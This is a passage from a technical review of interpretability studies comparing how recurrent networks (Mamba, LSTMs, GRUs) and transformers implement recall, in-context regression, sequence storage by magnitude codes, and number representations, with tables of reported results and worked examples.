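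To find which of the 48 layers move the relevant information between tokens, they blocked this movement in all layers, then unblocked one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90 percent. Layers 15 and 39 were in every resulting set, and layer 39 always came first. Patching showed that the convolution in layer 39 shifts each name one position forward, and that the layer writes the relevant information to the final token. Wang and colleagues saw the same shift on this task in Mamba-130M.

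To change the model's answer, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso then averaged the input to layer 39's recurrence over 50 to 100 occurrences of each name, subtracted the average for the name in the prompt, and added the average for another name. In more than 95 percent of cases, the new name's logit rose above the original's. An average from any of the first three name positions also worked in the other two, but not in the second sentence, where names are repeated. The model therefore seems to represent a repeated name differently from a new one. The convolution in layer 39 reaches back too few tokens to detect the repetition, so an earlier layer must detect it.

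Mamba's circuit is only partly known, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not compare it step by step with the one in GPT-2. They found the delay in Mamba models of different sizes and on different tasks, but this does not show that Mamba and GPT-2 find the indirect object in the same way.

### Recall in one layer or two

*Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) compares more architectures on associative recall, a task close to induction. State-space models are the family of recurrent models that includes Mamba. In the task, a sequence lists pairs of keys and values and then repeats one key, and the network must produce the matching value. For example, the answer to A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C is 3. The keys and values are tokens, not the vectors in an attention layer. Arora and colleagues trained small two-layer networks from scratch on sequences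 with 32 pairs and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens.

They corrupted the relevant key, then restored the clean vector at one position between the first and second layers. If restoring the vector at the value brings the answer back, the first layer has attached the key to the value, as in the transformer's induction circuit. If restoring it at the final token does so, the first layer has already retrieved the answer. The table gives the probability of the right answer, in percent, for networks with vectors of 256 entries:

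| Architecture | Clean | Key corrupted | Restored at the value | Restored at the final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

Based alternates short convolutions with a simplified form of attention that has no softmax. It solves the task the way the transformer does, while the other three models in the table complete the whole task in their first layer. Two other architectures, H3 and BaseConv, hardly learned it. In a separate test of one-layer models, attention failed, while Mamba reached 96 percent accuracy, compared with 91 percent with two layers.

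So far, this contradicts the conclusion that Mamba and transformers use the same algorithm. But restoring vectors between layers can't reveal steps within a layer, so Arora and colleagues also restored the output of Mamba's convolutions. In nine of the ten Mamba networks that had at least partly learned the task, the first layer's convolution moved the key's information to the next key in the list. The recurrence then did the retrieval. They conclude that Mamba performs induction, with both steps in one layer.

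In the notation used for induction, the key is A, the value is B and the next key is the token after B. Wang and colleagues found that the pair enters the recurrent state at that token, so the same delay appears in a model trained on ordinary text and in tiny networks trained only on recall.

### Where the two studies differ

The two studies largely agree on what Mamba does, but whether Mamba and transformers use the same algorithm depends on the definition. Wang and colleagues compare the order of operations, which is the same in both architectures. Arora and colleagues also compare where the intermediate result is stored, by layer and token, and find that the architectures differ. A researcher who looked for the pair in the residual vector at B, where a transformer stores it, would therefore miss it in Mamba.

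Their interventions also tested different things. Wang and colleagues removed information from a clean run and showed that the model needs it, while Arora and colleagues restored information to a corrupted run and showed that one vector is enough. Arora and colleagues did not examine the inside of a layer in DeltaNet or Hyena, so it is unknown whether these models form pairs the way Mamba does.

Training and task matter as well. In ordinary text, related words often aren't neighbours. After reading "John had chicken and Mary had pork", answering who ate the chicken means linking words that could be any distance apart. Arora and colleagues built an artificial version of this task, called Associative Treecall. A random grammar generates sequences with a tree structure, and the network has to find the parent of a given symbol. Mamba matched or beat every other architecture at all sizes, and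 again did the retrieval in a single layer.

Without its short convolutions, Mamba no longer learned associative recall, but it still reached 93.4 percent on the hierarchical task, slightly more than Based with 92.2. Restoring the vector at the value now recovered most of the performance lost by corrupting the key, so Mamba without convolutions had learned two-layer induction, as a transformer does. This recovery is harder to interpret than in the first task, because the grammar makes some answers more likely than others and a network can partly guess them even when the key is corrupted. Still, the result suggests that a recurrent network can learn the transformer's solution, though Mamba may not need it when a convolution offers a shorter route.

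Arora and colleagues found that induction had no advantage on pairs that had not occurred in training. The attention model's accuracy fell from 96 to 68 percent on these pairs. Of the other architectures, H3, which uses direct retrieval, generalised best in several settings.

### Failure to learn and inability to compute

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, disagree about the role of the convolution. They trained one-layer networks on a variant of associative recall that asks for several values per sequence. Mamba scored 99 percent with its convolution and 98 percent without it. Attention scored 2 percent alone and 99 percent with an added convolution. The attention result supports the view that a convolution can replace the transformer's first head, but Mamba's recurrence can also solve the task without a convolution. Okpekpe and Orvieto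 did not trace how it does so.

They attribute many reported failures of recurrent models to training. In more than 3,000 runs, Mamba learned recall only within a narrow range of learning rates (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights), while attention learned it across a wide range. Arora and colleagues also tried many learning rates, but could still have missed the right one for Mamba without convolutions. Some of their other results also suggest training problems. DeltaNet scored 85 percent with vectors of 64 entries but only 56 percent with 128, although a larger network should not have less capacity for the task.

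Okpekpe and Orvieto say that Mamba's training doesn't resemble the formation of induction heads, but they report a bump in its loss curve like the one that accompanies induction heads in transformers. A loss curve can't show which circuit has formed, so patching the trained networks would be a better test.

Some limits on what a network can compute remain however well it is trained. *Where Should a Gate Look?* (2026) proves that a recurrent model whose state is a single number can solve induction tasks of any length if its gates depend on the state. If the gates depend only on the current token, the model fails on at least one task with three possible tokens and sequences of length five. An LSTM's gates depend on its hidden state, while those of Mamba's recurrence depend only on the layer's current input. But Mamba's state holds many numbers and its convolution mixes several tokens, so the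 proof doesn't apply to the full model.

### Retrieval in larger models

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, studied retrieval in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In a multiple-choice question, a "gather" head summarises each option in the vector of its last token, and an "aggregate" head in a later layer picks the summary that fits. Bick et al. describe Mamba the same way, treating the recurrence's weights between tokens (the $M_{tj}$ of the knockout experiments) as attention weights.

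In a shortened version of Llama-3.1-8B, one head of each kind was enough for a score of 66 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Without either of them, the score fell to about 25 percent, which is chance. The recurrent models Llamba-8B and Falcon-Mamba-7B needed more aggregate heads to do less well:

| Shortened model | Aggregate heads kept | Share of the full model's score |
|---|---|---|
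| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 98% |
| Llamba-8B | 2 | 95% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 4 | 86% |

Bick and colleagues also restricted the remaining heads to attending only where the theory requires, and report that the models kept their accuracy. They conclude that both architectures converge on the same two-stage strategy, though the recurrent models spread their weights more smoothly over neighbouring tokens and so retrieve less precisely.

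Llamba is weak evidence of convergence because its developers trained it to imitate Llama-3.1-8B. Its gather and aggregate heads appear in the same layers as Llama's, 16 and 17. Falcon-Mamba is a better test. The gather-and-aggregate description is also quite general. Many retrieval methods could first summarise segments and then choose among them, so two models could fit the description but differ in what their summaries contain.

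Bick and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Arora and colleagues to the latter's use of shallow models and artificial tasks. Evidence of induction inside a single Mamba layer narrows the disagreement, but the number of layers still differs.

Attention does most of the aggregation in hybrid models. In Zamba2-7B, which has about six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer, disabling nine attention heads at the final token lowered the MMLU score from 64 to 35 percent, while scores on tests of general knowledge stayed at about 70 percent. A circuit found in a purely recurrent model may therefore be missing from the recurrent layers of a hybrid.

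### Regression in LSTMs and transformers

An LSTM and a transformer differ more clearly in regression, where the network has to calculate the answer, than in these recall tasks, where it copies something from the text. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained both on sequences of up to 40 examples $(x_i, y_i)$, where $y_i = w \cdot x_i$ and $w$ is a hidden list of 20 numbers that changes with each sequence. The network's weights stay fixed while it predicts the next $y$, so it must work out $w$ from the examples.

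One way is online gradient descent, which corrects its estimate $\hat w$ after each example and then discards the example:

$$\hat w_{k+1} = \hat w_k + \frac{y_k - \hat w_k \cdot x_k}{\lVert x_k \rVert^2}\, x_k$$

Suppose $w = (2, 1)$. The first example is $x = (1, 0)$ with $y = 2$, and the second is $x = (0.6, 0.8)$ with $y = 2$. The estimate starts at zero, becomes (2, 0) after the first example, and becomes (2.48, 0.64) after the second. It now fits the second example exactly but gives 2.48 instead of 2 for the first.

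Newton's method uses all the examples at once. If the rows of $X$ are the inputs and $S = X^\top X$, it improves an approximation $M$ to the inverse of $S$:

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad \hat w_k = M_k X^\top y$$

If $S$ were the number 4 and $M$ started at 0.1, the next values would be 0.16, 0.218 and 0.246, which quickly approach 1/4. On the two examples above, the method converges to the correct (2, 1).

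Fu and colleagues listed each network's errors over a sequence and computed the cosine between this list and the errors of each method:

| Method | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's method | 0.991 | 0.920 |
| Gradient descent on all examples | 0.957 | 0.916 |
| Online gradient descent | 0.806 | 0.954 |

The transformer is closest to Newton's method and the LSTM to online gradient descent. Quite different methods make similar errors early on, and after one example, online gradient descent and an exact solution make the same prediction. Since the data contain no noise, an exact solution makes no errors once it has seen 20 examples, so its similarity to any network depends almost entirely on the predictions before that point. The LSTM's similarity of 0.920 to Newton's method therefore doesn't mean that it nearly implements that method.

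The way the predictions develop is better evidence. Fu and colleagues trained a new readout for each layer and found that the transformer's predictions improved with depth, with each middle layer improving them about as much as three steps of Newton's method. Ordinary gradient descent would need exponentially more steps to match this. In the LSTM, the first layer's predictions were as good as the tenth's. The LSTM also fitted recent examples better than older ones, as online gradient descent does in the example above. Fu and colleagues don't claim that the transformer runs Newton's method, since a related method, BFGS, matched the transformer in a similar way. They compared predictions without intervening on either network's activity, so the steps inside the networks remain unknown.

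They suggest that the LSTM learns online because its memory is limited. But an exact solution needs only $S$ and $X^\top y$, which a network could update after each example. With 20 unknowns, these contain 230 distinct numbers, however many examples there are. An LSTM with ten layers and 5.3 million parameters has roughly 256 units per layer, so in principle it has room to store them. It may instead have difficulty learning to compute and use them. *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression* (2025) reports the same kind of online learning in a single trained Mamba layer, so the behaviour is not unique to LSTMs.

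## How network size changes what linear methods can find

The LSTM's regression results suggest that a network large enough for a solution doesn't necessarily learn it. Size can also change how a recurrent network stores information, even when architecture, task and training stay the same. Róbert Csordás and colleagues showed this in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* by training GRUs of six sizes to repeat a sequence. Linear methods could locate every token in the largest networks but none in the smallest, even though the smallest also solved the task.

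### Looking for one subspace per position

Each network reads one to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, followed by a marker. It then has to output the same tokens in the same order, receiving at each step the token it just produced. After training on a million sequences, the 48-unit network repeated 95 percent of new sequences correctly, the 64-unit network 97 percent, and the networks with 128 to 1,024 units nearly all of them. To repeat a sequence correctly, a network must hold all of it in the hidden state after the last input token.

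Csordás and colleagues used interchange interventions to find where each token is stored. These are a form of activation patching in which the researcher predicts the exact output in advance. For example, the network reads a base sequence, "XdYc", and a source sequence, "b4a1". The researcher overwrites the parts of the base state that are supposed to store the tokens at positions 1 and 3 with the same parts of the source state. If those parts store exactly the tokens at those two positions, the network will output "bdac".

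The difficulty is knowing which parts to copy, because a position need not correspond to particular units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a way to learn them, called distributed alignment search. It looks for a rotation $R$ of the activity space after which each concept has its own coordinates. In the version for the GRUs, an edit at position $k$ is

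$$\hat h = R^\top\big(m_k \circ R h_{\text{source}} + (1 - m_k) \circ R h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

where $m_k$ is 1 for the coordinates assigned to position $k$ and 0 for the others, and $R^\top$ rotates the result back. Training adjusts the rotation and the assignment until the edits produce the desired outputs as often as possible, while the GRU's own weights stay fixed. The search can give positions different numbers of coordinates and leave some coordinates unassigned, for instance to store the length of the sequence.

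Csordás and colleagues also searched for subspaces that store pairs of neighbouring tokens. In "bdac", the pairs are bd, da and ac, so changing the d means replacing both bd and da. Pairs suit a network that receives its own output. After producing a d, it can retrieve the pair that starts with d and output the second token. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five networks of each size. The last row shows a third kind of edit, based on magnitude.

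| Edit | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| One subspace per pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| One magnitude per position | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

Both the 64-unit and 512-unit networks can repeat the third token of a sequence, but a researcher who looked only for one subspace per position would conclude that only the 512-unit network stores it. The paper's introduction includes the 128-unit network among those with a subspace for each position, but at that size the single-position edits almost always failed and the pair edits worked about half the time.

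The success of a linear search in the 256-unit network also depends heavily on which concept the researcher chooses. Searching for pairs instead of single tokens raises the success rate from 18 to 97 percent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in a transformer trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces reached 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for the player's own pieces and the opponent's reached 99 percent. A linear search may therefore fail only because the researcher was looking for the wrong concept.

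### Storing a sequence by magnitude

In the two smallest networks, neither linear search worked. Csordás and colleagues proposed that these networks give every token the same direction wherever it occurs and mark its position by magnitude. This is the onion code mentioned earlier, and a vector with two entries is enough to show how it works. Let the tokens be A = (3, 1), B = (1, 4) and C = (2, 2), and let the three positions have the scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence B, A, C then becomes

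$$h = (1, 4) + 0.1\,(3, 1) + 0.01\,(2, 2) = (1.32,\ 4.12)$$

In both entries, the digit before the decimal point comes from B, the next from A and the last from C. To read the sequence, a network first finds the token closest to $h$, which is B, and outputs it. Subtracting B leaves (0.32, 0.12). Multiplying this by 10 gives (3.2, 1.2), which is closest to A. Subtracting 0.1 × A leaves (0.02, 0.02), and multiplying this by 100 gives exactly C.

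Replacing the A with a C requires adding the difference between the two tokens at the scale of the middle position:

$$(1.32,\ 4.12) + 0.1\,\big[(2, 2) - (3, 1)\big] = (1.22,\ 4.22)$$

Peeled in the same way, the new vector gives B, C, C.

No single direction can isolate the middle token. If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the vectors of the three tokens, a linear readout with weights $w$ gives

$$w \cdot h = w \cdot x_1 + 0.1\,(w \cdot x_2) + 0.01\,(w \cdot x_3)$$

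The readout can ignore the first token only if $w \cdot x$ is the same for A, B and C. But the middle position uses the same three vectors, so the readout would then ignore the middle token too. Rotating the coordinates doesn't help, because the same argument applies to every direction.

The clue to this code came from the GRU's update gate $z_t$, which sets how much of a newly computed candidate $u_t$ replaces the old state:

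$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \circ h_{t-1} + z_t \circ u_t$$

In a 1,024-unit network, individual gates closed abruptly at different positions. In a 64-unit network, all the gates closed gradually and together. If each candidate depends only on the current token, invented gate values for a three-token sequence show what a unit holds at the end:

| Gate at the three tokens | Content of the unit |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | First token |
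| 1, 1, 0 | Second token |
| 1, 1, 1 | Third token |
| 0.5, 0.05, 0.005 | 0.47 × first + 0.05 × second + 0.005 × third |

Abrupt closing gives each position its own units, while gradual closing puts all the tokens into the same units at different scales.

Csordás and colleagues also built a simple model that uses this code by design, shrinking the scale by a factor of 0.4 at each token. The factor has to be below 0.5 so that each token's scale is larger than all later scales combined. With 0.4, the later scales add up to at most two thirds of the current one. All five trained copies of the model repeated every test sequence correctly.

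Numerical precision limits the length of a magnitude code. If each token's scale is 0.4 times the previous one's, the ninth token has a scale of about 0.0007, while rounding a number just above 1 to the 16-bit format bf16 can introduce an error of up to 0.004. The GRUs learned magnitude codes easily even at this precision, perhaps because many units store the same tokens.

To test the idea on the GRUs, the researchers learned a vector $e$ for each token and a scale $s_j$ for each position $j$, and replaced a token by computing

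$$h' = h + s_j \circ (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g \circ \gamma^j + \beta j + b$$

Here $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ are learned and have one entry per unit. The edit worked in 87 percent of cases at 64 units. Fixing $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, which removes the exponential decay, reduced success to 21 percent.

The tests in the earlier table differ in difficulty, because the single-position search replaces about half of the tokens at once, while the magnitude edit replaces one. But this can't explain the difference in the small networks. If each magnitude edit succeeds independently 83 percent of the time, three in a row would all succeed in 57 percent of cases, while the linear edits succeeded in none.

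### Whether the linear search simply failed

The search might have missed subspaces in small networks, which have fewer coordinates to divide among the positions. To check, Csordás and colleagues trained a second set of GRUs that received only padding tokens while producing their output. Without their earlier outputs as input, these networks couldn't remove stored tokens one at a time, so they had to store the sequence in another way.

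In the networks without feedback, the search found a subspace for each position at 128 units, with 100 percent success, and subspaces for pairs at 64 units, with 95 percent success. So the method can find linear codes in a 64-unit GRU. At 48 units, no edit succeeded more than 24 percent of the time, but this network also had trouble with the task, so the negative result for 48 units has no equally convincing control.

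The control also shows that small size doesn't force a network to use magnitudes. The researchers note that a code with one direction for each combination of token and position would need around 300 directions (30 symbols at nine positions make 270), whereas a magnitude code needs only 30. But the 64-unit network without feedback repeated nearly every sequence using a linear code. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) also proves that the number of features a linear code can hold grows exponentially with the number of neurons, even if each feature must be linearly readable. Among the networks with feedback, size alone changed the code, but the magnitude code emerged only when the network was small and could use its own output to peel off the layers.

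Probes on the 64-unit networks confirm that reading the state depends on feedback. The table gives the percentage of sequences that each probe decoded entirely correctly:

| Probe | Network trained with feedback | Network trained without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 89 |
| Small nonlinear network (MLP) | 4 | 95 |
| New GRU without feedback | 25 | 98 |
| New GRU with feedback | 98 | 100 |
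| Peeling probe for magnitude codes | 97 | 96 |

The MLP's failure shows that replacing a linear probe with a nonlinear one may not be enough. The information is present, but a probe that outputs the whole sequence at once can't easily extract it. The probes that work decode one token, use the result to update the state, and then decode the next.

Linear decoding can also succeed where linear editing mostly fails. In the 256-unit network with feedback, a linear probe recovered 89 percent of the sequences, but swapping one subspace per position worked in only 18 percent of cases. A study that used only probes would therefore have placed the change to a linear code at a smaller network size than a study that used interventions.

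The success of the magnitude edit isn't enough to show that a network uses a magnitude code. The edit worked in 94 percent of cases in the 1,024-unit networks, which have a subspace for each position, and in 76 percent of cases in the 128-unit networks without feedback. Its scales can differ from unit to unit, so it can concentrate a change in the units that store a particular position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the edit approximates the sharply closing gates by combining many rates of decay. The case for magnitude codes in the smallest networks therefore rests on several results together: the linear edits and ordinary probes fail, all the gates close at the same time, and the magnitude edit works.

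Any learned edit could also perform part of the task itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that flexible nonlinear maps achieved nearly perfect intervention scores throughout a network's training. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so they may have learned part of the task too. The magnitude edit is less able to do this because it receives only the position, the old token and the new one, and the unchanged GRU must still produce the whole sequence.

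### A later test on English words

In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) tested the magnitude code in an LSTM that repeats English words as sequences of phonemes (speech sounds). The network has 128 units, the smallest size that repeated all 30,000 training words perfectly. They combined the hidden state and cell state into one vector and took the change in that vector at each phoneme as the phoneme's contribution.

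The contributions became smaller towards the end of a word, as a magnitude code predicts, but their direction also changed. The same phoneme had similar directions at neighbouring positions and nearly perpendicular ones at distant positions. Part of this shift in direction could come from measuring contributions by the change in cell state. An LSTM also fades its old cell state at each step, so the change includes some removal of earlier phonemes.

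Momeni and colleagues therefore compared edits that replaced one phoneme. Half of the edits should have turned a real word into an invented one, and the others should have done the reverse:

| Edit | Invented word as target | Real word as target |
|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| Subspaces covering two positions | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Magnitude edit from the GRU study | 63.1% | 90.1% |
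| Magnitude with rotation ("spiral") | 72.3% | 92.7% |

The spiral edit had fewer parameters than the original magnitude edit and was better mainly from the fourth position onwards, where the magnitudes are small and close together. A version with steadily decaying magnitudes and no rotation reached 64 percent on invented words, so the rotation accounts for the improvement.

It is less certain that the LSTM literally rotates each phoneme's direction. In the published formula, the rotation acts on the vector of scales, which then multiplies the difference between the phonemes entry by entry. The factor on each entry therefore oscillates as it shrinks and can change sign. This changes the direction of the edit from position to position, but not in the way that rotating the difference itself would.

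Real words also introduce an effect that can't be seen with random sequences. The spiral edit succeeded 72 percent of the time for invented words, but 87 percent of the time for those whose three-phoneme combinations all appeared in the training words. Some failed edits may therefore result from the English sound patterns the decoder learned, rather than from a mistaken account of how the LSTM stores positions.

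A code whose directions gradually change falls between a pure magnitude code, where the directions stay the same, and separate subspaces, where they are perpendicular. Larger networks might rotate the directions more at each position. Momeni and colleagues propose testing this because their results come from a single network.

### Five processes in one network

Small recurrent networks don't always have nonlinear codes. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained networks on sequences produced by five independent processes running in parallel. At each step, three of the processes each emit one of three symbols, and the other two each emit one of four. Each of the $3^3 \times 4^2 = 432$ combinations has its own token, so the token itself doesn't show that it combines five symbols.

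To predict the next token, a network has to estimate the hidden state of each process. It could do so in two ways, which a smaller example with two processes illustrates. Suppose the first process is in state A with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise in state B, and the second is equally likely to be in state C or D. A joint code stores the probabilities of AC, AD, BC and BD:

$$(0.4,\ 0.4,\ 0.1,\ 0.1)$$

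A factored code stores only 0.8 and 0.5, in separate subspaces. When the processes are independent, these two numbers determine the other four. Each of the five processes in the experiment needs two numbers, so a factored code takes up 10 dimensions. A joint code takes up $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, and about 136 of them account for 95 percent of the variance.

Linear regression recovered the state of all five processes from plain recurrent networks and LSTMs. This alone doesn't distinguish the codes, because the factors are linearly readable from a joint code as well. In the example, adding the first two entries gives 0.8. Shai and colleagues therefore counted how many principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activity varies most, they needed to explain 95 percent of the variance:

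| Network | Width | Components for 95% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 32 | About 10 |
| Plain recurrent network | 64 | About 16 |
| Transformer | 120 | 11 |
| Factored code | | 10 |
| Joint code | | About 136 |

An LSTM of width 32 spread its activity over more components than the plain network of the same width, and resembled a plain network about twice as wide. Comparing these networks with the joint code's 136 components can be misleading, because a vector with 32 or 64 entries can't have that many. The recurrent network of width 256 is more informative because it has enough room for the joint code, and its activity was still much closer to the factored prediction.

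Shai and colleagues also measured whether the factors occupy perpendicular subspaces in the transformers. The dimensions of the five factors' subspaces added up to 14, and the combined subspace had 12, so they overlapped only a little. For the recurrent networks, the evidence is the regression and the number of components. Both are consistent with a factored code, but the factors could still share some directions.

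### Why the two results differ

In the repeat task, a larger GRU had a more linear code. In the five-process task, the factors were linearly readable at every width, and wider plain networks used somewhat more dimensions than necessary. These findings are compatible because "small" means something different in each task. A 48-unit GRU has to distinguish 270 combinations of token and position, whereas a 32-unit network in the five-process task has to track only 10 numbers.

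The tasks also use the stored information differently. The GRU uses its stored tokens one at a time, in a known order, and receives each output as its next input. The five-process network uses all its factors at once to predict the next token, so it cannot read them out one at a time. Training networks with fewer than 10 units on the five processes would show whether having too few units leads to a nonlinear code in that task too, or just to worse predictions.

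Networks can also discard information when they run short of space. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews experiments in which recurrent networks had to reproduce input features after a delay. With $d$ features and a delay of $\tau$ steps, a network must keep track of $d(\tau + 1)$ combinations of feature and age. Networks with two units maintained five features with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two steps, and one with longer delays. They tended to either keep a feature for the whole delay or drop it. A concept that can't be found in a small network may therefore be missing rather than stored nonlinearly. One way to tell is to test whether the network can still do a task that requires the concept.

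These results complicate comparisons between a small recurrent network and a large transformer. If a linear method finds a concept only in the transformer, the cause may be the recurrent network's size rather than its architecture. A GRU with 64 units and a GRU with 1,024 units would also differ in the same test.

### Magnitude codes in transformers

Csordás and colleagues suspect that magnitude codes can also arise in transformers and state-space models, because large language models must fit a vast number of features into a fairly small residual stream. They did not test this. A transformer has less need to pack a whole sequence into one vector, since attention can retrieve tokens separately.

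*Order by Scale* reports a magnitude code in a small attention-only transformer built for a controlled experiment. The model encoded the order of items by their relative magnitudes in a weighted sum. For two items, the sum could be 0.7A + 0.3B for A before B, and 0.3A + 0.7B for B before A. Both sums contain the same two directions, so a list of the features present wouldn't reveal the order.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can still capture this kind of information. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* describes SAEs trained on the small transformer, whose task was to copy ordered pairs. One feature's activity correlated at 0.81 with how much more the model attended to the first item than to the second. Scaling this feature made the model swap its two outputs in 50 percent of all cases and 78 percent of cases where the feature was active. Comparing architectures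 only by whether features are active, as Nagaraj and colleagues' overlap measure does, would miss such information, but correlating feature strengths could detect it.

Larger language models provide more evidence that order is encoded as a direction. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) found that models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters use a vector representing order of mention to retrieve facts from a list in the prompt. The vector's direction stayed nearly the same when the list contained new names, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97, and almost reversed when the order was reversed, with cosines of −0.85 to −0.96. This held at every size tested, so the code did not change with size as it did between small and large GRUs.

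Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on the residual vectors of seven transformers with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes did about as well when every vector was scaled to length 1, while probes given only the length were close to chance. These concepts are therefore not stored in the vector's overall length.

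This doesn't rule out an onion code, because scaling a vector to length 1 leaves the proportions within it unchanged. In the example above, it would multiply the contributions of B, A and C by the same factor, so their scales would still have the ratio 1 to 0.1 to 0.01. A test for an onion code would have to change the magnitude of one token's contribution relative to the others.

The overall length of activity vectors does matter for some of what transformers do. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) changed either the direction or the length of these vectors in Pythia models, moving them the same distance each time. Changing the direction increased the prediction loss up to 43 times as much. But changing the length did more harm to subject–verb agreement, lowering accuracy by 20.4 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for direction.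 The experiment doesn't show that length encodes the order of tokens.

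## Number representations that look alike but decode differently

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained several architectures on the same text and compared how they represent the last digit of a number. All the networks had the same representation by one measure, but the LSTM's had almost nothing in common with the others by a second measure.

### Periods in the number embeddings

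Many tokenizers have a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so a model looks up one embedding $e(n)$ for each. In numerical order, these vectors form a sequence, and a Fourier transform measures how strongly the sequence repeats at each frequency:

$$F_\nu = \frac{e(0) + z\,e(1) + z^2 e(2) + \dots + z^{N-1} e(N-1)}{\sqrt N}, \qquad z = \exp(-2\pi i \nu)$$

Here $N$ is the number of embeddings and $\nu$ is a frequency, so $1/\nu$ is the period. If part of $e(n)$ repeats every ten numbers, its contributions to $F_{0.1}$ add up instead of cancelling. The total power at period $T$ also includes faster waves that fit into the period a whole number of times:

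$$\Phi_T = \lVert F_{1/T} \rVert^2 + \lVert F_{2/T} \rVert^2 + \dots + \lVert F_{(T-1)/T} \rVert^2$$

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) found that a few frequencies dominate the number embeddings of GPT-2-XL, with similar patterns in other pretrained models. Models trained on addition from scratch were less accurate unless they were given pretrained embeddings. These embeddings evidently contain something useful for arithmetic, and the dominant frequencies looked like a sign of it.

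Fu, Zhou and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in a much wider range of systems, including transformers such as Llama-3 and DeepSeek-V3, the recurrent models Mamba, Falcon-Mamba and xLSTM, the hybrid Kimi-Linear, and two older sets of word vectors, GloVe and FastText. The pattern may not be quite universal, since *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that the embeddings of one transformer, OLMo 2 32B, hardly show it.

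### The same peaks without a network

The peaks also appear when the transform is applied only to how often each number occurs in text. Writers prefer round numbers. In *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023) counted 14,819 uses of 100 in a large collection of British English, but only 881 of 99 and 429 of 101. In their statistical model, being a multiple of ten makes a number about twelve times as frequent as its size and other kinds of roundness would predict. Being a multiple of five has almost no further effect.

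A preference for multiples of ten is enough to produce peaks at periods 5 and 2. A sequence that is 1 at every multiple of ten and 0 elsewhere has a Fourier transform with equally high peaks at periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2, because its nonzero terms add in phase at the frequencies 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. A peak at period 2 therefore doesn't show that a model distinguishes even numbers from odd ones.

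Embeddings can easily encode word frequency. The networks that Fu, Zhou and colleagues trained use the same matrix to look up tokens and to score the next one. When the next number is hard to predict from the context, the scores should follow the numbers' overall frequencies, so the embeddings need a direction that varies with frequency. That direction separates 30 from 31 but does little to distinguish 33 from 37.

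This weakens one argument for shared representations. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared eight transformers from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found that their number embeddings had the same 63 strongest Fourier frequencies. Random word pieces showed no such agreement, but they are a poor control for how often tokens appear in text, because they have no natural order in which those counts could be periodic. Other results in the study are harder to explain by token counts alone. For example, probes built from sine waves usually recovered a number's exact value from middle-layer activity with more than 80 percent accuracy, even for numbers not used to train the probes.

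### Reading the last digit

Fu, Zhou and colleagues therefore added a second test, training a linear probe to sort the numbers by their remainder after division by $T$, written $n \bmod T$. For $T = 10$, the remainder is the last digit. They call it spectral convergence when models share the Fourier peaks, and geometric convergence when the remainders are linearly separable in all of them.

Because chance accuracy depends on the number of classes, they report Cohen's kappa:

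$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

Kappa is 0 at chance and 100 percent for a perfect probe. For ten classes, a kappa of 85.4 percent corresponds to an accuracy of 86.9 percent. The score is informative only for numbers left out of the probe's training, because the embeddings in this study have 1,024 entries each, and a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of 1,000 such vectors.

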